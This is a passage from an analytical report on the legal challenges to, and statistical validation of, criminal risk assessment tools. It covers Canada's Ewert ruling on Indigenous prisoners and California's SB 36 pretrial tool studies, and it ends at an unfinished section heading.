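The outcome then depended on what Ewert had to prove. The appeal court had required evidence that the tools probably gave false results for Indigenous people. The Supreme Court asked only whether the service had taken reasonable steps to make sure the tools were accurate for them. The service clearly had not, because it had known of the concern since 2000 and had already stopped using some other tools on Indigenous prisoners after testing them on that group. Similar research on the five tools at issue would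 have been difficult but feasible. The majority also relied on the same law's principle that prison practices must respect cultural differences and respond to the needs of Indigenous peoples.

Ewert also claimed violations of the Charter, Canada's constitutional bill of rights, but the lack of research weakened those claims. To show that using the tools was arbitrary, Ewert had to prove that they had no rational connection to predicting risk. The discrimination claim failed because no evidence showed that the tools overestimated Indigenous prisoners' risk. Ewert's expert, the psychologist Stephen Hart, believed the tools were probably biased to some degree but could not say whether the bias was tolerable or profound. Determining that would have required the study that the prison service had not done.

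Two judges dissented in part. Justice Rowe, writing for both, read "information" as facts such as age and criminal record, and thought Ewert should have asked a court to review particular decisions instead. Rowe also asked how valid a test must be to count as accurate, and whether the service would have to test its tools separately for Métis prisoners, for people living on and off reserves, and for women. The majority did not answer these questions, but any analyst designing the study would have to address them.

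### A declaration without a deadline

The trial judge had barred the service from using the scores on Ewert, and planned to extend the ban to other Indigenous prisoners until a study confirmed that the tools were reliable. The Supreme Court did not restore that order, because the trial judge had based it partly on a Charter claim that the Supreme Court rejected, and the justices had heard no argument about what orders could follow from breaking section 24(1) alone. They issued a declaration, a formal statement that the service had broken the law. The declaration did not cancel any past decisions, and it left Ewert free to start new proceedings to seek a further remedy.

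The majority said that if the service wanted to keep using the tools, it had to research whether they worked differently for Indigenous prisoners. Depending on the results, it might have to stop using them or change how it used them. This went further than the Loomis ruling in Wisconsin, which allowed judges to use scores from a locally untested tool as long as they saw a warning. But the court set no deadline or standard of accuracy, and did not require an outside researcher. The law firm Nelligan Law reported that the Canadian Association of Elizabeth Fry Societies, which had intervened in the case, objected that the court had "left it up to CSC to research its tools."

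The Correctional Investigator, the ombudsman for federal prisoners, called on the service to explain publicly in 2019–20 how it would respond to the ruling, and to hire independent experts to test every risk tool it used on Indigenous prisoners. Indigenous Watchdog reproduced the recommendation.

### What researchers found about the tools

In one direct response, Lee, Hanson and Blais (2019) combined five Canadian samples of men convicted of sexual crimes, 653 of them Indigenous and 1,560 White. Their unfunded study, *Evaluation of Risk Assessment Tools for Indigenous Individuals*, tested Static-99R, which revises the Static-99 tool Ewert had challenged, and the related Static-2002R. The table gives the AUC for sexual reoffending, with results from a 2012 study by Babchishin and colleagues for comparison.

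| Tool and study | Indigenous men | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Static-99R, 2019 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Static-2002R, 2019 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Static-99/R, 2012 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Static-2002R, 2012 | 0.61 | 0.76 |

Lee and colleagues also checked calibration, which the 2012 study had not done. Static-99R's predicted rates closely matched the recorded rates for Indigenous men, while Static-2002R overestimated them. Public Safety Canada, the federal department that published the report, concluded in its summary that there was now enough evidence to use Static-99R with Indigenous men, but not Static-2002R.

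The evidence is weaker than that verdict suggests, mainly because the groups were small. The ten-year AUCs for Static-99R came from 375 Indigenous and 848 White men. If about 20 percent of the Indigenous men and 15 percent of the White men reoffended within ten years, the 95 percent confidence interval for the gap between the two AUCs runs from about −0.03 to 0.15. The tool might rank Indigenous men as accurately as it ranks White men, or much less accurately. The rejection of Static-2002R rested on only 101 Indigenous men. On the same assumption, its AUC for them could be anywhere from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.75, better than the White group's figure. Testing Métis, First Nations and Inuit men separately, as Rowe's questions imply, would widen these ranges further.

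The two groups also had different base rates, meaning the share who reoffend. Official records showed new sexual offenses within five years by 16.2 percent of the Indigenous men and 11.9 percent of the White men. This difference made the calibration check important because the tools' norms come mostly from White men. But the check relies on those records, and Lee and colleagues cite evidence that police are more likely to arrest Indigenous people. If that is true of these offenses, a tool could match the records perfectly and still exaggerate the difference in how often the two groups offend.

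A third difficulty is that an item may mean different things in different cultures. Static-99R includes an item on whether a victim was unrelated to the offender, and Lee and colleagues note that people from a culture with a broader idea of family may understand "unrelated" differently. They found that, of the three traits underlying the tools, general criminality predicted reoffending in both groups, but the traits linked to deviant sexual interests and to aggression against strangers predicted it less well for Indigenous men. A tool can have an acceptable overall AUC despite such differences.

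Hanson helped create both tools and trains people to use them. The federal government holds the copyright, and none of the three researchers receives royalties. Hanson's involvement makes the unfavorable result for Static-2002R more credible, but the favorable one for Static-99R needs independent confirmation.

A much larger review, *Too risky to use, or too risky not to* (Olver, Stockdale and colleagues, 2024), supports the service on some of the other tools. It combined 91 studies from several countries, covering 59,693 Indigenous people and 237,729 others. Most tools predicted moderately well, though often better for one group than the other, especially when they relied on unchangeable facts such as criminal history. The Psychopathy Checklist and the Violence Risk Scale, including its version for sex offenders, were among the best predictors and showed some of the smallest gaps between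 the two groups. Ewert had challenged both the checklist and the sex offender version. Olver helped design the sex offender version, so the review has the same weakness as other developers' studies. The researchers acknowledge in the abstract that some of them co-wrote tools under review.

The two weakest predictors were the Static Factors Assessment and the Dynamic Factors Identification and Analysis–Revised. The service uses both in its own intake assessments, but neither was among the five tools Ewert challenged. A lawsuit tests the tools that a prisoner knows about and can find an expert to criticize, which may not be the ones that work worst.

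A second meta-analysis, *Risk assessment and recidivism among Indigenous and non-Indigenous persons* (2025), pooled data on 86,409 people for three families of tools, including the Psychopathy Checklist. The median correlation between scores and reoffending was 0.28 for Indigenous people and 0.29 for non-Indigenous people, though results varied widely between studies.

At trial, the government's expert testified that all five tools were valid and free of cultural bias for Indigenous prisoners. Later research makes the claim of validity look reasonable for at least three of them, if "valid" means that higher scorers reoffend more often. The claim that they are free of cultural bias is still too strong, because similar correlations for Indigenous and non-Indigenous prisoners don't establish calibration, and the good calibration result for Static-99R covers only men whom officials had already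 identified as having high risk or needs. If the service had done this research in the early 2000s, it might well have been able to defend keeping some of the tools.

### The scale used on every new prisoner

The ruling covered five specialized tools. The Custody Rating Scale affects far more people, because staff use it to help decide whether each person entering federal prison goes to minimum, medium or maximum security. The Auditor General of Canada's *Systemic Barriers* (2022) found that the service had last validated the scale in 2012 and had never validated it for Black prisoners. Its developers built it more than 30 years before the report, using a sample of men.

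Between April 2018 and December 2021, staff placed 11 percent of Indigenous men and 15 percent of Black men in maximum security on arrival, compared with 6 percent of White men. Among women, they placed 8 percent of Indigenous prisoners and 2 percent of White prisoners there. The scale gives extra weight to age and prior convictions, and Indigenous and Black prisoners are younger on average when they arrive. Even a scale that predicts misconduct accurately can therefore assign a larger share of them to maximum security.

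Staff decisions added to the difference. When the scale recommended minimum security, staff moved 46 percent of Indigenous men to a higher level, compared with 33 percent of non-Indigenous men. For women, the figures were 53 and 27 percent. The auditors examined 20 cases in which staff had placed Indigenous prisoners higher than the scale recommended. Policy required staff to consider whether culturally appropriate options could reduce the person's risk, but none of the files showed that they had. Validating the scale would not have caught this problem, which was in how staff acted on the result.

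The service accepted the Auditor General's recommendation to review the scale with outside experts. In February 2023 its commissioner, Anne Kelly, told a parliamentary committee that four experts were helping to revalidate it, and that the University of Regina was working "at arm's length" on a new classification process for Indigenous prisoners and women. The Supreme Court had set no dates, but in *Systemic Barriers* (2023) the House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Accounts listed target dates for the service's studies and asked it to report by the end of that year on any resulting changes to the scale.

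The studies came out in 2023. The summaries for Indigenous men and Indigenous women both announce that the scale "continues to hold predictive validity." They give the share of people at each recommended level who were later involved in at least one incident in prison:

| Group | Minimum | Medium | Maximum | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, new sentence | 39% | 68% | 93% | 0.70 |
| Men, back after revoked release | 29% | 43% | 61% | 0.58 |
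| Women, new sentence | 55% | 74% | 91% | 0.64 |
| Women, back after revoked release | 41% | 49% | 70% | 0.57 |

The scale ranks new arrivals fairly well, but it is not much better than guessing for people returned to prison because their release was revoked. The same rating also means different things for the two groups. Returning men rated maximum had fewer incidents than newly sentenced men rated medium, though the returning men's shorter stays may explain part of the difference.

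Even the better figures may overstate how well the scale predicts incidents. The service counted incidents over the rest of each sentence, so people who stayed longer had more time to get into trouble. Guards may also watch prisoners in maximum security more closely and record more of what they do. If so, a high rating leads to more recorded incidents, which then make the rating look accurate. The summaries do not report how well the scale predicts escapes or danger to the public, which also help determine security level. Neither summary compares its results with those for non-Indigenous prisoners, although Ewert's complaint was about a difference between the two groups.

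For newly sentenced Indigenous women, the security level that staff finally chose predicted incidents better than the scale did, with an AUC of 0.71. The service took this as evidence that professional judgment works. In its data, staff raised and lowered these women's levels equally often. But the data end in the 2018–19 fiscal year, and most of the lopsided decisions that the auditors found came later, so the study was already out of date on this point when it was published.

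The *CSC Research Progress Overview* (2025), which the service published after the Correctional Investigator asked for better updates, reported that the scale was valid across groups and mentioned no changes to it. The service was still developing a tool to help staff consider Indigenous prisoners' social history and strengths. Kelly had presented the University of Regina's work as the basis of a new classification process, but it was now one of several sources "informing current strategies." The overview did not describe any study by the service of the five tools in the Ewert case.

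Indigenous people make up about a third of federal prisoners and 4 to 5 percent of Canada's population, according to Justice Department figures cited in Niigaan Sinclair's October 2026 column, *Indigenous offenders need a new path to justice*. The prison service does not control arrests or sentences, which largely determine the Indigenous share of prisoners, but it does control security levels. The Auditor General found that people who start in minimum security are more likely to have parole by the time they first become eligible.

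## California's statewide study of pretrial tools

Unlike the Supreme Court of Canada, which left the prison service to research its tools in its own time, California's legislature set deadlines. Senate Bill 36, which became law in October 2019, requires every local public agency that scores people for a court before trial to validate its tool by July 2021 and at least once every three years after that. The state also provided help through a $75 million pilot program that funded pretrial services in selected counties. The Judicial Council of California, which makes policy for the state's courts, collected those counties' records and carried out the validation studies.

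The council published its results in June 2021. Its staff started with 134,253 assessments and ended with about 23,000 usable cases. Only three of the 15 sites they listed had enough cases to test for racial and gender bias.

### What the law requires

The March 2019 version of the California Legislature's *Pretrial release* (2019) was stricter. It called for validation every six months and defined a validated tool as one that research had shown to be accurate and to minimize bias. The Legislature later lengthened the interval to three years but still required proof that the tool minimized disparate impact. A further amendment replaced that proof with a duty to measure "any disparate effect or bias" and dropped economic circumstances and disability from the kinds of bias that agencies had to examine.

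Under the final text, an agency validates a tool by measuring its accuracy and its bias by gender, race or ethnicity, whatever the results. An agency would therefore comply even if its tool did no better than guessing. The longer interval was realistic, since eight of the 15 sites could not produce 200 usable cases from about 15 months of records.

The rules on openness, by contrast, became stricter. The March draft told agencies to consider, before choosing a tool, whether they could publish its items and points. The California Legislature ultimately required agencies to ensure they could, and also to publish their validation studies. This rules out a product like COMPAS as long as its maker keeps the weights secret.

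The law sets no penalty for an agency that misses the deadline and does not require it to stop using the tool. The deadline is January 1, 2021, in the enacted text, the California Legislature's *CA SB36* (2019), but July 1 in the Judicial Council's documents. The main pressure on agencies was supposed to come from a list, kept by the council, of agencies that had met the requirements. The council's web page on the law, *Pretrial Release*, offers data reports, validation studies and a report on bias, but its description of them mentions no such list. If the council has published one elsewhere, a defendant or a journalist would have trouble finding it.

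### From 134,253 assessments to 23,353 cases

The council gave about $68 million to 16 pilot projects covering 17 counties, from Los Angeles to Sierra. It had considered applicants' ability to collect data and willingness to share it, so these counties were probably better prepared for a validation than most.

For its *Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool Validation* (2021), the Judicial Council needed four sets of records. Sheriffs supplied jail bookings, probation departments supplied scores, courts supplied case outcomes and warrants for missed hearings, and the state Department of Justice supplied arrests, including those in other counties. For most counties, the records ran from October 2019 to December 2020. Adding up the council's county figures shows how many cases survived each step:

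| Step | Cases left | Lost at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments | 134,253 | – |
| Matched to a jail booking | 111,913 | 22,340 |
| Court case finished | 58,422 | 53,491 |
| Person released before trial | 23,456 | 34,966 |

The council's text gives the final number as 23,353, a difference of 103 that the council doesn't explain. With either number, about one in six assessments was usable.

Matching failed because most counties keep jail, probation and court records in separate systems. Los Angeles matched all but about 1 percent of its assessments, while Sacramento went from 16,808 assessments to 6,018 matched bookings and accounted for nearly half of the total loss at this step. Alameda and Tuolumne had more matched bookings than assessments. Tuolumne had 343 assessments and 491 matches, so some assessments there must have matched more than one booking. The table therefore understates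 the matching problems.

The largest loss came from unfinished cases, because the council wanted to observe each person for the whole pretrial period and the pandemic had slowed the courts. Waiting for a final outcome also favors cases that end quickly, in which people have less time to miss a hearing or get arrested. The council's regressions adjusted for the number of days each person was free, but its AUCs did not.

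The remaining loss again comes from the selective labels problem, because people who stayed in jail had no chance to fail on pretrial release. Across all sites, 40 percent of people with finished cases had been released. In Alameda County only 12 percent had been, so its results describe a small minority of the people its staff scored.

Some information was missing even for the usable cases. The council discarded its data on supervision because the quality was poor. If close supervision kept some high scorers from being arrested again, the tools would look less accurate than they were. Courts had also reported many outcomes late or not at all. Depending on the tool, 32 to 38 percent of people had a new arrest, but only 12 to 18 percent had an arrest that led to recorded charges. Prosecutors may have declined to file charges in many of the other cases, or the charges may be missing from the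 state's files.

### Which counties had enough cases

The council published accuracy results only for samples of more than 200 people. It tested for bias only in samples with at least 1,000 people overall and more than 200 in each group it compared. Besides the Ohio form and the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the pilot counties used the Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument (VPRAI), which Virginia's criminal justice agency developed, and two variants of it.

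| Site | Tool | Assessments | Usable cases | What the council could test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | PSA | 73,437 | 13,247 | Accuracy and bias |
| San Joaquin | VPRAI | 26,950 | 6,715 | Accuracy and bias |
| Sacramento | PSA | 16,808 | 1,303 | Accuracy and bias |
| Ventura | Ohio | 3,747 | 725 | Accuracy |
| Alameda | VPRAI, revised | 4,766 | 368 | Accuracy |
| Santa Barbara | VPRAI, revised | 1,573 | 247 | Accuracy |
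| Sonoma | PSA | 1,902 | 218 | Accuracy |
| San Mateo | VPRAI, revised | 1,583 | 165 | Neither |
| Calaveras | PSA | 301 | 63 | Neither |
| Yuba | Ohio | 284 | 49 | Neither |
| Napa | Ohio | 588 | 45 | Neither |
| Tuolumne | PSA | 343 | 17 | Neither |
| Kings | VPRAI, other variant | 691 | 13 | Neither |
| Nevada and Sierra | Ohio | 222 | 12 | Neither |
| Modoc | Ohio | 226 | 4 | Neither |

Santa Barbara had another 265 usable cases from the original VPRAI, but the council did not report a county result for them because the county had changed tools during the pilot. Tulare, the sixteenth project, is not in the council's table.

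Even the counties that passed the 200-case threshold could learn little from so few people. A standard formula by Hanley and McNeil estimates how far an AUC might be off by chance. Call the AUC A, the number of people who had the outcome m, and the number who did not n. The variance of the AUC is then approximately:

[A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] ÷ (m × n)

Q₁ is the chance that two people who had the outcome both scored higher than one person who did not, estimated as A ÷ (2 − A). Q₂ is the chance that one person who had the outcome scored higher than both of two people who did not, estimated as 2A² ÷ (1 + A).

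A county might have 200 usable cases, a tool with an AUC of 0.65, and an outcome that happens to 10 percent of people, about the rate of new violent arrests in the study. Then m is 20, n is 180, Q₁ is about 0.48 and Q₂ is about 0.51. The variance is 0.0048, and its square root, the standard error, is 0.07. The 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from 0.51 to 0.79.

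The council rated AUCs on the scale that Yolo's consultants later used, with "poor" below 0.55, "fair" up to 0.63, "good" up to 0.70 and "excellent" above that. The interval covers all four ratings. For a more common outcome, such as any new arrest, it would narrow to about 0.57 to 0.73, which still covers fair to excellent.

Narrowing the margin of error to 0.05 either way for the rarer outcome would take about 1,500 usable cases, which only Los Angeles and San Joaquin had. At roughly its pace during the study, Yuba would need more than a decade to collect that many, but the law requires a new validation every three years.

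The threshold for bias tests is also low. If two groups of 200 people each had a 10 percent outcome rate, a tool's AUCs for them would have to differ by about 0.19 for the difference to be statistically significant. The test would often fail to detect that a tool ranked people well in one group and little better than chance in the other.

To deal with small counties, the council combined data from all counties that used the same tool. This gives narrower intervals, but one county dominates most of the combined samples. Los Angeles supplied 89 percent of the PSA cases, San Joaquin 96 percent of the VPRAI cases and Ventura 87 percent of the Ohio cases. Modoc, a county of fewer than 10,000 people in the far northeast, contributed four people to the Ohio result, which mostly reflects Ventura's suburbs and farm towns northwest of Los Angeles. The law lets an agency without usable data rely on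 a similar California county, but Ventura is not very similar to Modoc.

### What the study found

All four tools that the council could test ranked people better than chance. Their AUCs for new arrests were good or excellent, and failure rates generally rose with the score. They did worse at predicting violence, the outcome that probably worries judges most. Three rated only fair on it, and the fourth, the revised VPRAI, rated good.

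In the statewide study, the Ohio form rated fair at predicting missed court dates and good at predicting new arrests. Yolo County's study of the same form three years later found nearly the opposite. The two studies used different follow-up periods, and Yolo's figure for new offenses is based on few cases, so the form's accuracy may differ less than these results suggest. Still, a Yolo official relying on the statewide result would have expected the form to predict crime better than missed hearings, while the county's own data suggest the reverse.

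The results by race depended on the tool and the outcome. Among people with the same medium or high PSA score, Black defendants had fewer new arrests than White defendants, and fewer arrests that led to charges. The PSA therefore overstated Black defendants' risk of arrest relative to White defendants'. But Black and Hispanic defendants had more violent arrests than White defendants whom the tool had rated the same.

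The finding on new arrests is what critics of risk tools would expect. A score based on criminal history will exaggerate Black people's risk if police arrest them more readily for the same conduct. Uneven policing would also distort the data on new arrests, as with the Canadian records on Indigenous men, so the true gap in offending at a given score could be larger than the study shows.

The VPRAI ranked Black defendants less accurately than White or Hispanic defendants on missed court dates and new arrests. Black defendants with low scores had these outcomes more often than White defendants with the same scores, while those with high scores had them less often. A judge who trusted the score would have been too lenient with low-scoring Black defendants and too strict with high-scoring ones. On both tools, women had fewer new arrests than men with the same score, though on the VPRAI they missed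 court more often.

The council also checked whether the PSA's racial pattern held within counties, and found it in one large county but not in another. Only Los Angeles and Sacramento had enough PSA cases for this comparison. Sacramento, which had a tenth as many as Los Angeles, was probably the county without a clear difference. In 2022 the council repeated the work with about eight times as many Sacramento cases and found racial differences there on every outcome it tested, so the earlier result most likely reflected a shortage of data.

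The council's summary began with the good and excellent ratings and said "further research is needed" on the group differences. The council had not developed any of the tools, but the legislature had asked it to expand the use of risk tools as well as validate them, which gave it some interest in favorable results. It still published the unfavorable results in enough detail for critics to use.

### What counties could do about bias

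Senate Bill 36 also required the council to recommend, by July 2022, ways to reduce bias. The Judicial Council of California's *Bias Mitigation in Pretrial Processing* (2023) came out that January and made four recommendations: look for bias at every stage from arrest onward, have agencies work together on policy, keep paying for data collection, and pay for experts to help counties adjust their tools. None of them changes the points any tool assigns or advises any county to stop using one.

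The council explained that the law does not say what a county should do when a validation turns out badly. The county can keep a tool that doesn't meet its goals, or drop it and perhaps return to a worse system. Changing the points a tool assigns without a proper analysis could make it invalid, and many counties lack the staff to do one. The council noted that validating a tool takes much the same skills and data as improving it, so a county could do both at once. This advice is sensible but helps only counties that have the skills and data.

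In the council's example, women with a score of 5 have a 19 percent chance of a new conviction, while men with the same score have a 24 percent chance. The simplest correction is to give men and women different scores. Adding race or gender to a formula can make it more accurate for everyone, but it may be unconstitutional, and the council said that counties would need legal guidance before trying it. One alternative the council cited, from research by the Center for Court Innovation, is to release people on less serious charges without scoring them and use the tool only for serious charges. In that research, this approach removed the racial disparity that using the tool alone would have produced.

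The council defended the tools mainly by arguing that bias in a formula is at least visible. California police arrested Black people at a rate of 7,104 per 100,000, compared with 2,534 for White people, and nobody had comparable data on how judges decided before the pilot. Dropping a tool because a study found bias might only move the bias into decisions that nobody studies. This is a fair argument for continuing to measure bias, but it would be stronger if the measurements led to changes. No rule defines how much bias is too much, so a county can publish an unfavorable validation every three years without changing anything.

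The Judicial Council of California could not tell whether the tools had made decisions fairer or better. In January 2023, it wrote that the pandemic had left any before-and-after comparison "impossibly confounded." Six months later, in its final report on the pilot, which had assessed 422,151 people, it told legislators that the data suggested "an overall positive impact." The January statement is more convincing, because the pilot started just before an emergency order set bail at zero for most misdemeanors and lower-level felonies.

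### What central help achieved

The second round of validations is the best evidence that the state's approach worked. Sacramento's report, the Judicial Council of California's *Sacramento PSA Validation* (2022), used data up to January 2022, a year more than the first study had. The number of counties with enough cases for a test of racial bias rose from three to eight:

| County | Usable cases, 2021 study | Usable cases, 2022 study |
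|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 13,247 | 24,972 |
| Sacramento | 1,303 | 10,476 |
| San Joaquin | 6,715 | 4,816 |
| Ventura | 725 | 2,440 |
| Alameda | 368 | 2,439 |
| Sonoma | 218 | 1,546 |
| San Mateo | 165 | 1,372 |
| Tulare | – | 1,146 |

San Joaquin's total fell, possibly because the first study had included older assessments. Seven of the eight counties had at least one statistically significant difference by race or ethnicity. Tulare did not, but it had the fewest cases and so the least chance of detecting one. Six of the eight counties could also test for gender bias.

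Few of these counties could have done this alone. For many, the pilot was the first time anyone had joined records from all the agencies involved. The council also used the same definitions of failure everywhere, so Sonoma's results can be compared with Ventura's. Yolo could not compare even its own two studies. The California Courts Newsroom's *Pretrial Programs Released More Defendants Before Trial, Decreased Rearrest Rates* calls the results the first large-scale evidence of tool accuracy in California, which is plausible because the study had nearly 50,000 usable cases.

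The smallest counties gained the least from the study. Even with another year of data, Calaveras, Kings, Modoc, Napa, Nevada, Sierra, Tuolumne and Yuba were still missing from the table. Counties outside the pilot, such as Yolo and Sutter, had to arrange their own validations.

### Keeping the data coming

The law also requires the council to publish figures on pretrial release every year, but only for agencies and courts with enough funding to supply the data. By the end of 2024, only the pilot courts had the systems to do so. The Judicial Council of California's *SB 36* (2024), published that December, draws on more than 1.4 million jail bookings but has large gaps. About 66 percent of cases had no ZIP code, so the council left out the neighborhood breakdowns that the law requires. Those breakdowns would have come closest to a check on bias by income, which the law requires only "if feasible."

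Four of the pilot counties stopped sending records on individual cases because their computer systems could not support it. Modoc stopped in 2021, Sierra and Tulare in 2022, and Kings at the start of 2023. Tulare stopped the same year it first had enough cases to test for racial bias. The four counties now send totals, which analysts can't use to validate a tool because totals do not link a person's score to what that person did.

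Los Angeles was a bigger loss because it had supplied half of the usable cases in the 2022 study. It paused its submissions in January 2023 while the county replaced its case management systems. Even a county with plenty of cases and money can lose its ability to validate a tool because of a software upgrade.

The Judicial Council of California's *Report to the Legislature* (April 2026) describes progress on some of these problems. Los Angeles was sending test files again, and they now separated new arrests from other bookings, which its old system could not do. Santa Clara was joining the case-level system. The council's staff had also noticed that San Joaquin's number of scored bookings was not growing as it should, which a probation department without an analyst might have missed. They traced the problem to how the county's files matched up and helped fix it.

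In the same report, the council corrects several of its own earlier figures. It had reported 1,102,000 bookings of men for the 2022–23 fiscal year, instead of the correct 485,000. Staff had forgotten to limit the count to one year, a mistake that the council's central expertise did not prevent but did later catch.

All 58 of California's trial courts now use risk tools, and pretrial agencies produced 191,381 risk reports in the year to June 2025. Only 33 courts sent the council all the data it required for that year. Thirty-seven counties use the PSA or are moving to it. They said they chose it because it needs no interview, relies on information available at booking and saves staff time. Alameda, San Joaquin and Ventura, which are among the counties that switched, met the threshold for bias tests in 2022 with their previous tools, so those local validations are now out of date.

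Other improvements can also make a validation outdated. The California Courts Newsroom cites a study by Alameda's court in which reminders about court dates raised attendance from 47 to 87 percent. If that is right, the share of people missing court fell from 53 to 13 percent, and any forecast based on the old rate would be about four times the new rate. The tool might still rank people correctly, but a judge who took the forecast literally would detain people who only needed a text reminder. Fifty-three counties now send reminders.

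Under the three-year rule, the next round of studies was due by 2025. In training slides that year for probation chiefs, the Center for Effective Public Policy (2025), a nonprofit that supports courts using the PSA, still relied on the council's 2022 validation for its California results. One slide asked the chiefs whether their county had completed a local validation of the tool, with yes, no and not sure as the possible answers.

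State funding for the pretrial program fell from $70 million in 2024–25 to $63.95 million in 2025–26, and in April 2026 the council expected $48.95 million for 2026–27. The council has promised to help counties that keep sending case-level records "to the extent that resources and funding are available."

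## California counties that had to validate on their own

The Judicial Council's studies covered 17 of California's 58 counties. Any other county that scored people before trial had the same deadline but had to find its own data, analyst and money. Some relied on another county's data, others hired consultants, and Riverside County contracted with the company behind COMPAS for its assessment software. The results range from Yolo County's two full studies to a Mono County web page that relies on data from a county with four usable cases.

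### Relying on another county

Sutter County, north of Sacramento, uses the PSA. Its compliance page, *Pretrial Risk Assessment compliance with SB 36 & AB 3364*, links to a Judicial Council document and says the county uses data from Calaveras and Tuolumne because they are similar. But the council's 2021 study had only 63 usable cases from Calaveras and 17 from Tuolumne, too few for the council to publish a result for either county.

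Mono County, in the eastern Sierra, uses the Ohio form. Its *Pretrial Risk Assessment compliance with SB 36 and AB 3364* has nearly the same wording as Sutter's page and links to the same document, but relies on Modoc, which had the four usable cases. If one of those four people had failed, an AUC would have been calculated from three pairs, each comparing that person with one of the others. Without ties, it could only have been 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1.

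The California Legislature required borrowed data to be the most recent from a "similar jurisdiction," but the clause doesn't define similarity or set a minimum number of cases.

The council's pooled results include these three counties, but they supplied only about half of 1 percent of the cases for each tool, so Sutter and Mono rely mostly on cases from Los Angeles and Ventura. Separate results would not have helped much, because with the 80 cases from Calaveras and Tuolumne, an AUC of 0.65 and a violent arrest rate of 10 percent, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from 0.43 to 0.87.

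Sutter relies on Calaveras, which has no study of its own. Calaveras County Probation's *SB 36 Pretrial Release* instead refers readers to the council's website, but the council had decided that Calaveras had too few cases.

Pooled results can mislead a county even when the sample is large. In 2021 the pooled PSA results earned an "excellent" rating for new arrests. When the Judicial Council of California tested Sacramento separately in July 2022, with 10,476 cases, the tool rated only "fair" for new arrests, new charges, convictions and violent arrests, and "good" for missed court dates. About 93 percent of Sacramento's bookings were for felonies, compared with 57 to 81 percent in the 2021 samples, and people who resemble each other are harder to rank by risk. The council had also widened its definition of a new arrest to include local jail bookings, which may explain part of the difference.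 Sacramento could learn how the tool performed locally because the state had linked its records, but a county relying on the pooled rating would not have that information.

### Two consultants' studies in Yolo County

Yolo County's probation department started early, hiring the Bauman Consulting Group in April 2020, six months after Senate Bill 36 became law (Yolo County Probation, *PAT Validation Presentation to Judicial Council*, 2022). *Validation of the Ohio Risk Assessment System Pretrial Assessment* (Higgs, Payne and colleagues, 2021) reported the firm's results a year later, before the deadline. RDA Consulting's study followed in April 2024, within the three years the law allows.

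| | 2021 study | 2024 study |
|---|---|---|
| Years of data | 2016–2019 | 2020–2023 |
| Cases used for the AUC | 655 | 729 |
| Follow-up | No fixed period | Three months |
| Failure rate, low risk | 18% | 9% |
| Failure rate, moderate risk | 37% | 23% |
| Failure rate, high risk | 57% | 48% |
| AUC, any failure | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| AUC, missed court date | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| AUC, new offense | 0.61 | 0.58 |
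| AUC, broken release conditions | 0.65 | 0.67 |

The failure rates would probably have fallen even if nobody's behavior had changed, because some people in the 2021 study had much longer than three months to fail. A supervisor who compared the rates might still conclude that releasing people had become safer.

RDA Consulting told the county that the form's predictive validity had improved. The main evidence was a rise in the overall AUC from 0.67 to 0.72. By the Hanley and McNeil formula, a difference at least that large would occur about one time in ten if accuracy had not changed. The rise for missed court dates is too large to attribute to chance, but the earlier figure is doubtful because Higgs and colleagues reported AUCs for each type of failure after writing that calculating them was "not appropriate in this context."

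### Mistakes the county could have caught

The 2021 study defined failure as revocation of release for any reason. Its data covered 1,394 arrests, more than half of which had no score, partly because judges had sent some people straight to supervision. Higgs and colleagues still used revocation rates for all 1,394 as an initial test of racial bias, and found similar rates for Black, Hispanic and White defendants, at 40 to 42 percent. These rates don't measure how well the form predicted failure, which can't be tested in cases without a score.

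The study also misreported the original Ohio sample's success rate, 83.8 percent, as its failure rate. The Ohio developers had reported 73 failures among 452 people, or 16.2 percent. Yolo's overall revocation rate of 41 percent was therefore about two and a half times Ohio's failure rate, not about half of it as the study's comparison implied. Most of that gap exists because 53 percent of Yolo's revocations were for breaking release conditions, which the Ohio developers did not count. Without them, Yolo's rate is about 20 percent.

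A less obvious mistake concerns women. The form had an AUC of 0.61 for women and 0.70 for men, but the consultants reported no significant difference by gender. Under the chart for race, the appendix gives a test result with one degree of freedom and a p-value of 0.06. A test with one degree of freedom compares two groups, and the chart shows four racial groups, so this is almost certainly the gender result under the wrong heading. The p-value is just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and a careful reader would have asked for more data on women. In the 2024 study, the AUC gap between men and women was only 0.02.

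RDA Consulting's report has a similar slip, giving men's average score as 5.9 in the text and 4.9 in the table. Its more serious mistake is in the test for racial bias. The AUC was 0.67 for White defendants (95 percent confidence interval 0.60 to 0.73) and 0.79 for the 120 Black defendants (0.71 to 0.87). RDA Consulting reasoned that the difference might be due to chance because the intervals overlap. But two 95 percent intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference between the AUCs is statistically significant. These intervals imply that a gap this wide would occur by chance less than one time in twenty. The study compared four racial groups, which makes one such result less surprising, but the report's claim of "no detectable biases" is still too strong.

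A reader can find the Ohio mistake with a calculator, but finding the mistake about overlapping intervals takes some statistical training, which a department that contracts out its analysis may not have.

### How supervision can hide new offenses

The way the 2024 study counted failures may have made the form look worse at predicting new offenses than it is.

The counts for the three types of failure add up exactly to the total, so each person who failed appears under only one type. Someone whose release ends in the second week for breaking GPS rules can't commit a new offense in the community in the tenth week. Release ended this way for 24 percent of high scorers and 4 percent of low scorers, so supervision removed many of the people who had scored as most likely to offend.

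The table shows new-offense rates for everyone, and then without the people who failed for another reason:

| Risk level | Everyone released | Without other failures |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.9% (4 of 136) | 3.1% (4 of 128) |
| Moderate | 5.1% (14 of 273) | 6.3% (14 of 223) |
| High | 6.9% (22 of 320) | 11.6% (22 of 189) |

The differences are statistically significant in the last column but not in the middle one. The last column overcorrects because it leaves out people who were free for part of the three months and could have offended then. The true differences probably lie between those in the two columns. An analyst with the date of each failure could estimate them properly, and Yolo could ask for that in its next contract.

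The county could also ask how long each person was free. RDA Consulting wrote that it did not need to adjust for time because everyone in the sample had been on release for at least three months. But three months was the average, so many people must have been on release for less. The firm had excluded people released too close to the end of the data but kept people whose cases closed quickly. Someone whose case ended after two weeks without trouble therefore counts the same as someone who went three months without trouble.

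### Whether two officers would agree

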